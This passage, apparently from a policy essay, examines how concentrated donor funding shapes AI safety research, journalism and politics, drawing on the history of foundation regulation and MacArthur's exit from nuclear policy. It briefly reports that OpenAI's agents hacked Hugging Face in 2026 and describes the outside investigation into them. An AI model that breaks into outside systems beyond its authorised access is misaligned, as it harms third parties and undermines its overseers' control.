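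Private foundations supplied most of the money for campaign finance reform. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Campaign Finance Conspiracy* cites a count of about $140 million spent on reform from 1994 to 2004, of which eight foundations gave $123 million, or 88 percent. Pew gave more than $40 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Tussling over campaign finance*. That is a little under 30 percent of the total, so Pew was far less dominant than Coefficient is in AI safety.

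In March 2004 Sean Treglia, a former Pew programme officer, explained the strategy to journalists at the University of Southern California. He said Pew had tried to "create an impression that a mass movement was afoot" and that he had encouraged grantees never to mention the foundation. The journalists did not treat this as news. A year later Ryan Sager of the *New York Post* obtained a video of the talk and called the movement a scam. In a letter to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations and Blogs* (2005), Sager quoted Treglia as also saying that "if Congress thought this was a Pew effort, it'd be worthless."

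Pew replied that it had fully disclosed its grants. Treglia apologised for giving a false impression and denied that anyone had hidden anything. In his letter in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Philanthropy and Blogs Can Be a Dangerous Mix* (2005), he argued that scandals and John McCain's presidential campaign had created the demand for reform, while foundations had only informed the substance of the debate.

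The Center for Public Integrity, a Pew grantee, checked its archives, and its *Puzzling evidence* (2005) gives three examples of the center naming Pew as a supporter: in a 1998 book, in another book's acknowledgments in 2000, and at a press conference in June 2002. The first two came before President Bush signed the law, and the third came three months after.

The evidence does not support the charge of a secret campaign. Pew's own magazine had celebrated the foundation's role months before Sager's article. The election law scholar Richard Hasen doubted that Pew had fooled Congress, and a Washington lawyer quoted on the Volokh Conspiracy blog said everyone involved knew the issue was a technical argument among specialists. The blog's author replied that the amount of press coverage may have given ordinary readers a different impression. Treglia's remark about Congress is also hard to reconcile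 with his denial, and suggests that he, at least, wanted the money to be inconspicuous.

Grantees' disclosures also left out the most important fact about the movement's funding, which was that eight foundations were paying for most of it. Someone who read one group's acknowledgments would learn about only one grant. Somebody had to add up the grants across many organisations to see the overall pattern, as Manifund and Weiss-Blatt now do for AI safety.

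The research faced tougher scrutiny than the movement's reputation did, and it held up. Opponents of the law tried in court to discredit Pew-funded studies of political advertising but failed, and the Supreme Court upheld the law's main provisions in December 2003. Sager's article appeared 15 months later, so we cannot tell from this example whether earlier publicity would have stopped the law.

The dispute spread to journalism. Sager reported that National Public Radio (NPR) had accepted more than $1.2 million from foundations that supported reform, including at least $860,000 for coverage of money in politics. NPR disclosed its funders and said they had no contact with its reporters. *The Ripple Effects of the FEC's Rules on Political Blogging* (Hasen, 2005) pointed out that *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine, used $132,000 from the Carnegie Corporation for a special issue on campaign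 finance without disclosing the funding.

### The Tarbell Center's money for AI journalism

NPR is also among the first to benefit from a new fund for AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, plans to give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reports that the fund's first grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a show that technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. The fund's priorities include leading AI companies, lobbying, AI policy and the effects of AI on jobs.

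Tarbell depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient has supplied $23.1 million, or 89 percent, of the $26.0 million in grants recorded on Manifund's page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The next largest donor, Jaan Tallinn, has given 8 percent.

Tarbell is best known for its fellowship. Fellows train for three months and then report from a newsroom for nine, with salaries of $75,000 to $135,000, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. In autumn 2025 a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, gave money to Tarbell. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the writer, not about the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

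The disclosure was appropriate because readers could reasonably want to know about the connection. But the Future of Life Institute accounts for less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded funding, so readers learn little from its name alone about who funds the fellowship.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a broader charge. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, though some stories were favourable to AI. The review cannot show that Tarbell changed the coverage, because it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, many of whom also write about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres.

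*The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, makes a better argument, that Tarbell's funder can rely on the choice of fellows and never has to edit a sentence. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, staff member sawyer (2025) mentions vetting more than 2,000 applications, and the 2025 class had 16 fellows. The same post describes the aim of building a community of journalists who will "shape how the world understands transformative AI," though that aim does not specify what the public should conclude.

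Tarbell's rules mainly address interference after it has chosen someone to support. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one firewall between donors and the centre and another between the centre and newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said the centre did not interfere when Newton worked with it at Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

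Some editors may still decide that the arrangement damages trust too much. Tani, who praised some of the fellows' work, thought newsrooms should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view on the subject. His employer, Semafor, briefly had a fellow but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

OpenAI pays for journalism too. It committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). It also gave $10 million, half in credits, to a newsroom AI fellowship (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). A reader who dismisses Tarbell's fellows because of their funding should be equally cautious about these programmes.

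### Who investigated OpenAI's security incident

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of US states demanded transparency from OpenAI. A company that investigates its own failure has a reason to play it down, so outsiders are more likely to believe someone else's account.

OpenAI brought in METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the two groups' *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report disclosed that more than 700 agents had taken part, a number that The Jerusalem Post says had not been public before.

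Two of the three investigators had links to Coefficient. Cotra is a former programme officer there, and Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. That money made Redwood more independent of OpenAI, whose fees it did not need to survive, but not of Coefficient, which has personal and financial ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. A suspicious reader might therefore expect the investigators to be too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft. No published evidence shows that these links affected the findings.

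OpenAI's control over access was a more direct limit on the inquiry. The company asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It could also redact their report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Readers could make some checks of their own because OpenAI published a separate technical report the same day.

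Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended philanthropy's role in such work by telling Semafor that government moves more slowly and that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", The Next Web reports. This is a good reason to have outside investigators, but it doesn't justify having most of them rely on the same funder.

### Ties between Coefficient and Anthropic

The best-known tie is the marriage between Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky, then its executive director, was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Dario is chief executive. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, after leaving Open Philanthropy.

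The main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also had a financial tie to Anthropic. The company's 2021 announcement of its first funding round listed him as an investor. Tallinn led the round and Eric Schmidt took part. All three have since funded AI safety work, so an organisation that replaced Coefficient's money with Tallinn's or Schmidt's would still have a backer who had invested in Anthropic.

Muehlhauser, the Coefficient grantmaker, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. His work on AI policy grants could therefore affect the rules governing a company he helped oversee.

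These ties do not mean that Anthropic controls Coefficient. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Semafor. It is also unclear which policies a funder would support to help Anthropic. Licensing might protect the company from smaller competitors, as Deborah Raji feared in 2023, but strict limits on AI development would cost it money. Still, critics can damage a grantee's credibility without proving control. Crozier (2026) put "independent" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* because of such connections.

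Coefficient and people close to it have taken some steps to reduce the conflict. The 2017 disclosure was unusually frank, and Muehlhauser left the board. Press reports in 2025 said Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. That would stop him from profiting personally, but the money available for grants would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

### What disclosure, recusal and firewalls can repair

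Disclosure works best when it is prompt and readers know how to use it. Hasen argued in 2005 that information about who paid for coverage should appear alongside it, because readers need that information while judging the story. NBC's disclosure reached only those who saw the article after the complaint.

Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised failed to discount it enough. The advisers may have felt that exaggerating was fair once they had given a warning. Policy analysts have more to lose from exaggerating, but disclosing funding in a report does not guarantee that they will write carefully or that readers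 will be careful.

Groups can disclose their outlook as well as their funding. William Schambra, a conservative scholar of philanthropy, argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a World of Bloggers, Foundations Can Expect More Scrutiny* (2005) that foundations invite suspicion when they present themselves as neutral experts while trying to change policy. Transformer, Tarbell's publication, avoids some of this. In its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), the editors say they believe AI might soon transform society and could pose large risks, and they name Coefficient as their main funder.

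Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest stays out of the decision. At Transformer, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company directly, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. Such rules work when a colleague can take over from the person with the conflict, but they help much less when the main donor has the conflict, because every colleague depends on that donor. The Poynter Institute, a journalism school, released guidance for this problem in November 2026. According to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*, the guidance covers foundation board members, staff and donors with ties to organisations that their grantees report on, which traditional policies may miss.

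An editorial firewall keeps funders out of decisions about content. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* uses standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, under which an organisation keeps full authority over its content and gives donors no right to review it. This protects against funders changing a particular story. It does not prevent an agenda effect, because Tarbell can choose to fund reporting on lobbying rather than on medical uses of AI without editing either. Nor can it stop the kind of self-censorship that nuclear policy analysts admitted to Egeland and Pelopidas.

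| Safeguard | Problem it can reduce | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers do not know who paid | Readers do not know how much to adjust |
| Recusal | One decision-maker has a personal interest | The main donor has the interest |
| Editorial firewall | A funder changes or blocks a story | The funder chooses the people and subjects |

Investigations of AI companies could add a stronger check. After the next serious incident, a company could give the same records to two teams with different main funders and let each publish without seeing the other's draft. If a team funded by Coefficient and a team funded by a government agency reached the same findings, readers would have much less reason to care who paid for either report.

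## When funding becomes a political target

People who distrust a field because of its funders may ignore its advice. Politicians can go further and use the funding as a reason to investigate or restrict the field. Backlash is organised political action that uses a field's funding as a charge against the field or its funders.

Backlash, as defined here, is both organised and directed at a group's funding. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. That is criticism, because an article is not a political campaign. A company that lobbies against a licensing bill because compliance would be expensive is organised, but this is ordinary policy disagreement because its objection has nothing to do with who funds the bill's supporters. A campaign to strip those supporters'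 funder of its tax exemption because of what it funds would be backlash.

Concentrated funding might cause backlash, or it might only supply an argument to opponents who would have fought anyway. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

- Timing: if concentration is the cause, attacks should grow as one funder's share grows. If it is only an argument, they should follow threats to the opponents' interests.
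- Targets: if concentration is the cause, movements with many small donors should mostly escape. Otherwise they should face similar charges.
- Content: if concentration is the cause, attackers should dwell on the money. Otherwise it should be one complaint among many.

### The inquiries of the 1950s

In 1952 a House committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, investigated whether foundations were supporting communism. Its members found little abuse and thought foundations did the public a lot of good. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, considered that inquiry too gentle and led a second one, which held hearings in 1954. In its report, the committee's majority alleged that a few big foundations and the research councils they funded had formed a network with power over the social sciences and public policy. The committee's two Democrats dissented, and Congress did not act on the report.

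Reece's charge resembled the one critics now make against AI safety funders. It led to no new law, but 15 years later Congress voted by huge majorities to impose strict rules on foundations. Concentration alone cannot explain the difference, because big foundations already dominated social science funding in 1954.

### Ford's grants and the 1969 hearings

Wright Patman, a populist Democrat from Texas, began the next campaign in 1961. He complained that rich families used foundations to avoid tax and keep control of their companies. He cared less than Cox and Reece had about whether foundations leaned left or right, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*.

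The Treasury then did its own study of about 1,300 foundations. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (2000), by Thomas Troyer, who had worked on the subject at the Treasury, describes the results. In 1965 officials reported serious abuses at a minority of foundations. For example, about half of their large business holdings had produced no income for charity in the year surveyed. But they rejected the claim that foundations were dangerous concentrations of economic and social power.

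The Ford Foundation, by far the largest in the country, then gave the critics new material. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, became its president in 1966 and moved it further into civil rights and school reform. Three sets of grants caused most of the trouble:

- In 1967 Ford gave money to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, which registered voters in African-American neighbourhoods. Carl Stokes won a close election that year and became the city's first black mayor.
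- Ford paid for three experiments that gave parents and community leaders a say in running New York schools. Bundy also headed a commission that wanted to split the city's school system into 30 to 60 districts, as Philanthropy Roundtable's *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* recounts. In Ocean Hill-Brownsville, a mostly black part of Brooklyn, the new school board clashed with the teachers' union, which went on strike.
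- After the assassination of Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968, Ford gave eight of his former aides a total of $131,000 for travel and study. A foundation press release described this as providing "leisure and freedom from immediate financial concerns."

*The New York Times* reported the Kennedy grants less than a week before the House Ways and Means Committee opened its 1969 hearings on tax reform. *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty* (Fishman, 2020) describes how badly the hearings went for foundations. Bundy claimed the grants to the aides were educational, and the committee's senior Republican replied that they looked more like severance pay. Another member had arrived friendly to foundations but left thinking they would "have to be brought down a peg" if Bundy was typical.

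Other witnesses did the foundations as much damage. John Rooney, a congressman from Brooklyn, told the committee that a wealthy challenger had used his own foundation to win votes, announcing grants to churches and synagogues while campaigning. He warned his colleagues that this "probably will" happen in their districts. John D. Rockefeller 3rd said his charitable gifts had freed him from income tax since 1961, although he had chosen to pay 5 to 10 percent anyway. Many voters were already angry about tax loopholes, and the Treasury had disclosed that 21 people with incomes above $1 million had paid no tax in 1967.

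In May 1969 Justice Abe Fortas resigned from the Supreme Court after news that a financier's family foundation had agreed to pay him $20,000 a year for life. That December the House approved the final Tax Reform Act by 381 votes to 2 and the Senate by 71 to 6.

### What the Act restricted

Before 1969, a charity could lobby as long as this was not a "substantial part" of its activities, so a foundation as big as Ford had plenty of room to lobby. The 1969 Act replaced this test with penalty taxes on specific kinds of spending. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists the current ones, and Fishman and Troyer trace most of them to particular witnesses or grants.

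| Subject | What prompted the rule | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Partly Ford's New York school grants | A foundation pays a penalty tax on money it spends to influence legislation |
| Elections | Rooney's testimony | The same tax applies to money spent on influencing a particular election |
| Voter registration | Ford's Cleveland grant | Drives must be nonpartisan, cover at least five states and not serve just one election |
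| Grants to individuals | Ford's grants to Kennedy's aides | Travel and study grants need a selection process that the IRS has approved in advance, and a purpose such as a report or a better skill |
| Grants to groups that are not public charities | Ford's Ocean Hill-Brownsville grants | The foundation must account for how the group spends the money |

The lobbying rule has exceptions. A foundation can still pay for nonpartisan research on a policy, for example, or give technical advice to a legislature that has requested it in writing. This is why foundations can support policy think tanks.

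Under Section 4941 of the tax code, the IRS generally treats a foundation's agreement to pay a government official as self-dealing, the same offence as making a private deal with its donor. However, a foundation may agree to hire an official who is leaving government within 90 days, as long as the job starts after they leave.

### How much of the law came from Ford

Historians and lawyers disagree about Bundy's importance. The historian Stanley Katz called the Act a "congressional backlash" against Ford's "overtly policy-oriented behavior", in a passage quoted by the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog. A biographer of Bundy wrote that Congress had set out to punish him.

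Troyer thinks these accounts give Ford too much credit. The House had already passed limits on foundations' private deals, hoarded income and family businesses in 1950, though the Senate weakened them. The 1965 Treasury report revived these ideas, and they became the core of the 1969 law. He attributes most of the limits on what foundations could support to Ford's grants, and a new tax on their investment income to the general anger at the hearings. Troyer had helped develop the Treasury's proposals, so he had some reason to stress their role, but the 1950 bill supports him. Fishman takes a similar view and adds that even many of the limits on political activity only tightened or clarified older law.

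The opponents had motives besides concern about concentrated funding. Ford's voter registration grants threatened southern politicians, and its school grants angered a union. Whitney Young of the National Urban League told senators that black Americans saw the bill as an attempt to intimidate foundations just as their communities were beginning to benefit from them. The rule on elections came from a complaint about one candidate's foundation, which was far smaller than Ford. The Senate rejected a 40-year limit on foundations' tax exemptions, the proposal most directly aimed at long-lasting concentrations of wealth.

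Congress treated private foundations more strictly than public charities, which draw on broader support, because a single donor could control a foundation without outside scrutiny. This concentration of control within one organisation is different from one funder's share of a whole field, but politicians can easily confuse the two.

The Act also affected foundations that had done nothing controversial. The Capital Research Center reprints an account in which Alan Pifer, who then led the Carnegie Corporation, recalled that most were "appalled at finding themselves lumped together" with a few others, especially Ford. Katz thought the law frightened the major foundations into excessive caution. An official Rockefeller Foundation history, however, credits the Act with helping to restore Congress's confidence in foundations.

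### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Politico's reporting on congressional fellows drew attention to AI safety funding in 2023. The attacks became more openly political in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately questioned the motives of safety advocates. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that several safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

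The next month Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible, began among Oxford philosophers around 2009. Many of its members support malaria prevention or farm animal welfare, and others work to prevent catastrophes such as a loss of control over AI.

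Sacks took the $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the movement's donors. He argued that the money had changed public opinion, citing polling in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI. Roytburg (2025) reports this argument and the replies in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the movement was more fragmented than Sacks claimed. He pointed out that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the billionaires' main concerns.

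The comparison with China is weak evidence, because the two countries also differ in politics, press freedom and recent economic growth. A better test would compare Americans who had seen the funded material with similar people who had not. Sacks's charge still meets the definition of backlash, because a government official was using the funding to discredit a whole field.

### The attacks of September 2026

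The administration's campaign grew much larger after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. AI agents had hacked outside companies, and even executives who wanted to sell the technology had said publicly that they were worried. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". It also reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and that Sacks repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex.

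Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attribute the hostility to fears of falling behind China and of a stock market drop if AI development slowed. Neither fear depends on how many donors the safety movement has, and most of the officials' quoted remarks were about ideology, so only part of the campaign counts as backlash against funding.

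Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped launch effective altruism, replied in his newsletter with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He wrote that effective altruists had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and that most people who knew the movement's ideas supported them. His reply answers the charge that effective altruists care little for living people, but not the complaint that a few donors pay for most AI safety work.

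### The memo about Anthropic's chief executive

Later that month a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela among those who built its network. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covered their ties to the movement, including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky.

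The rest of the memo had little to do with money. Its author complained that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The author also complained about abortion, veganism and possible rights for digital minds. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety.

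Anthropic had already been distancing itself from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also denies being a member of the movement, though eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in its early days. The family and funding ties are real, but they are compatible with his denial. His denial also shows one way backlash does harm, by giving people with long-standing connections to a movement a reason to play them down.

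Dislike of effective altruism extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", but the donor had invested in an AI company, part of the industry that AI safety groups want to regulate.

### The *Stanford Review* and shared funders

In October the *Stanford Review*, a student publication, alleged that effective altruists had coordinated the calls for an AI slowdown in the days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face (Wang 2026). The companies disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns of AI systems. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to slow automated AI development.

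Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang connects them to effective altruism mainly through jobs and donations. Guidelight's Page Hedley, for example, used to work at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. His colleague Steven Adler gave to a political committee funded mostly by a group whose main funder is Anthropic.

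These ties show that the organisers knew people in the movement. They are weak evidence of a plan, because such ties are easy to find in a concentrated field. Coefficient gave 72 percent of the listed AI safety money in 2025. If someone picked three dollars of that money at random, the chance that at least one came from Coefficient would be:

1 − 0.28³ = 98 percent

If the largest funder had given only 20 percent, the chance would be 49 percent. A critic who traces the funding of almost any group of AI safety organisations will therefore find Coefficient, even if the organisations have never coordinated. Messages from before 21 July containing plans to exploit an incident would be much better evidence of coordination. The hack also explains the timing, since politicians and employees often respond to a shocking event within days.

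Some critics now object to how few people control the money. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that people who got rich from AI companies will turn to a small group of advisers, including Coefficient and Longview, to decide where to give. This complaint is harder to dismiss than the alleged conspiracy because it is largely accurate about who advises these donors.

### Election money and public opinion

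AI safety advocates have also become a political force. By mid-October 2026, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that cycle's elections, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). They supported candidates from both parties. One group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million with backing from technology workers.

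The 1969 rules prevent private foundations from paying for election campaigns, so the money has to come from individuals, companies and other kinds of organisation. This may make election spending less dependent on the main funder than research is. But critics who follow personal ties may not care which legal entity provided the money.

On the other side, AI executives and investors back a political committee called Leading the Future. It had more than $31 million left at the end of June and has supported over 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. The committee says people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition, because AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate.

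Each side's spending has encouraged the other's. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money. He feared a repeat of 2024, when the cryptocurrency industry's spending greatly influenced candidates. An industry prepared to spend this much on elections would probably have opposed strict AI laws even if a thousand small donors had paid for the research behind them.

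The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini report a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began. The result also weakens Adelstein's defence, made the year before, that ordinary people did not share the billionaires' fears. One poll is not enough to tell whether the funded message had got through, as Sacks could argue, because by then people had also heard about AI agents hacking companies and warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

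### Official action so far

No public tax or congressional action appears to have named Coefficient or another major AI safety funder. The closest cases involve other groups. In August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning nonprofits and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections. The groups it named included the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations.

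Senators objected in a letter of 2 September (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They pointed out that federal law makes it a crime for senior officials to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. The IRS's chief executive had told the committee earlier in the year that the president's criticism of his opponents did not influence the agency.

Later in September, House Republicans asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate anti-data-centre nonprofits that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState. Opposition to data centres comes from communities in both Democratic and Republican districts, and no single foundation built it, but it still faced accusations about its funding once it became a serious obstacle to the industry.

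### Cause or argument

| Case | Did one funder dominate? | Did the work threaten powerful interests? | Did opponents attack the funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatrics, 1980s to 2012 | Partly: the Hartford Foundation was a leading funder | Little | No known campaign |
| Ford's civil rights and school grants, 1960s | Yes, in the New York school projects | Yes | Yes |
| Opposition to data centres, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
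| AI safety, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In these four cases, attacks on funding follow the threat to powerful interests more closely than the concentration of funding. Four hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, but the timing of the attacks in AI safety also supports this pattern. Coefficient's estimated share of the field's funding fell to 54 percent in 2026 while the attacks grew, and they intensified within days of the calls for a slowdown. However, Coefficient's spending in dollars rose sharply, so the field's growing size may also have contributed.

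Concentrated funding therefore looks more like an argument opponents use than the reason they oppose the field. The argument still helps them because it is partly true and easy to document. Sacks would probably have attacked AI safety even if it had ten independent funders of similar size, but he would have found it harder to describe the field as the creation of a few billionaires.

Concentration also increases the damage an attack could do. If a future investigation stopped the grants that Coefficient recommends, it would cut off about half of the money listed for AI safety in 2026. If ten funders gave equal amounts, stopping one funder's grants would cut off a tenth.

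## What happens when the main funder leaves

An attack from outside is only one way for a field to lose its main funder's money. A foundation may also lose interest, lose its fortune, or fall into such disgrace that nobody wants its grants. Dependence is exposure to one decision, meaning how much of an organisation's work would stop if a single funder stopped paying. A rough estimate is:

Share of budget lost = share that came from the funder × (1 − fraction that others replace)

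Coefficient has supplied 89 percent of the Tarbell Center's recorded grants. If Coefficient left and other donors replaced a third of its money, Tarbell would lose about 59 percent of its grant income. A group that passes the replacement test might lose only the months its staff spent fundraising.

The reason for a withdrawal affects how long grantees have to prepare and who is in a position to help them.

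| Cause | Usual warning | Money already granted | Other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of strategy | Months or years | Grantees keep it | Can step in, but may wonder why the funder left |
| Loss of wealth | Weeks or months | Grantees usually keep it | May have lost money in the same crash |
| Scandal | Almost none | Grantees may have to return it | May avoid people linked to the scandal |

### MacArthur's exit from nuclear policy

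The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation began a programme on international peace and security in 1984 and became one of the largest private funders of work to reduce nuclear danger. Its web page *Nuclear Challenges* reports $460 million of grants over three decades, then $100 million more from 2015 to 2020 for a time-limited "Big Bet". Through the Big Bet, MacArthur sought a more stable system of international nuclear rules by 2025 and an agreement by 2030 to stop making weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate the stockpiles. In February 2021 it told grantees that it would leave the field after a last round of grants worth about $30 million.

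Estimates of MacArthur's share of foundation funding for nuclear security vary. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put it at about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors gave each year, or 32 percent. An opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, put it at nearly 60 percent for a single year. Databases often count a multi-year grant in the year it is awarded, which could explain much of the difference. By Toma's average, MacArthur provided a far smaller share of funding than Coefficient does in AI safety. But Toma, who had worked for an association of peace and security funders, thought the totals understated the effect of MacArthur's departure, because it gave large, flexible grants and some of its grantees had few other major backers.

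MacArthur said it left because its strategy would not succeed in time. The foundation had hired a consulting firm, ORS Impact, to evaluate the Big Bet. According to the foundation's summary of the results, grantees had produced many credible policy proposals, kept rival countries talking and contributed to some small steps by governments, but the number of nuclear weapons in the world had not changed much. The international rules were considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015, partly because of weaker American leadership. ORS saw no "clear line of sight" to the goals by their deadlines. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater gave the same explanation on behalf of the foundation's staff in *Hard choices and inspiring creativity*.

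The evaluation explains why MacArthur would drop the Big Bet, but not why it would leave nuclear policy altogether. ORS had tested one strategy against that strategy's own deadlines, and according to the summary, applying the findings to the wider field would be "a misuse of this report". In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association found it puzzling that the board had not simply chosen more achievable goals.

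Staff changes may also have mattered. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that Julia Stasch, the president who created the Big Bets, left in 2019. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020. So the people with the most reason to defend the programme had left before the foundation made its decision. John Palfrey, the new president, said that a foundation has to end programmes if it wants to change with the times.

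AI policy groups face a similar risk. If a funder judges a think tank by whether laws pass, the think tank can lose its grant when Congress ignores its bill on incident reporting, even if the bill is excellent.

### What happened to the nuclear groups

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, lost its largest grant, which was worth $335,000 a year, or 28 percent of its budget of around $1.2 million. In *‘A big blow’*, its director, Tierney (2021), wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" to ask for more donations. Tierney later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was very stable and would adjust. It was still publishing regularly in November 2026, which it could do because most of its money came from elsewhere.

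To make its exit easier for the organisations it considered most important, MacArthur spent $12.8 million of its final funding on flexible support for ten of them. ORS interviewed 68 grantees, experts and funders between December 2022 and July 2024 for the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Nearly half of the ten had found at least some replacement money, but most worried that they might not be able to keep working as before. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

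The ten organisations were large or central and had years of notice, so smaller groups may have done worse. Toma had predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The interviews suggest that the field did lose people, but nobody appears to have counted the lost jobs or closures.

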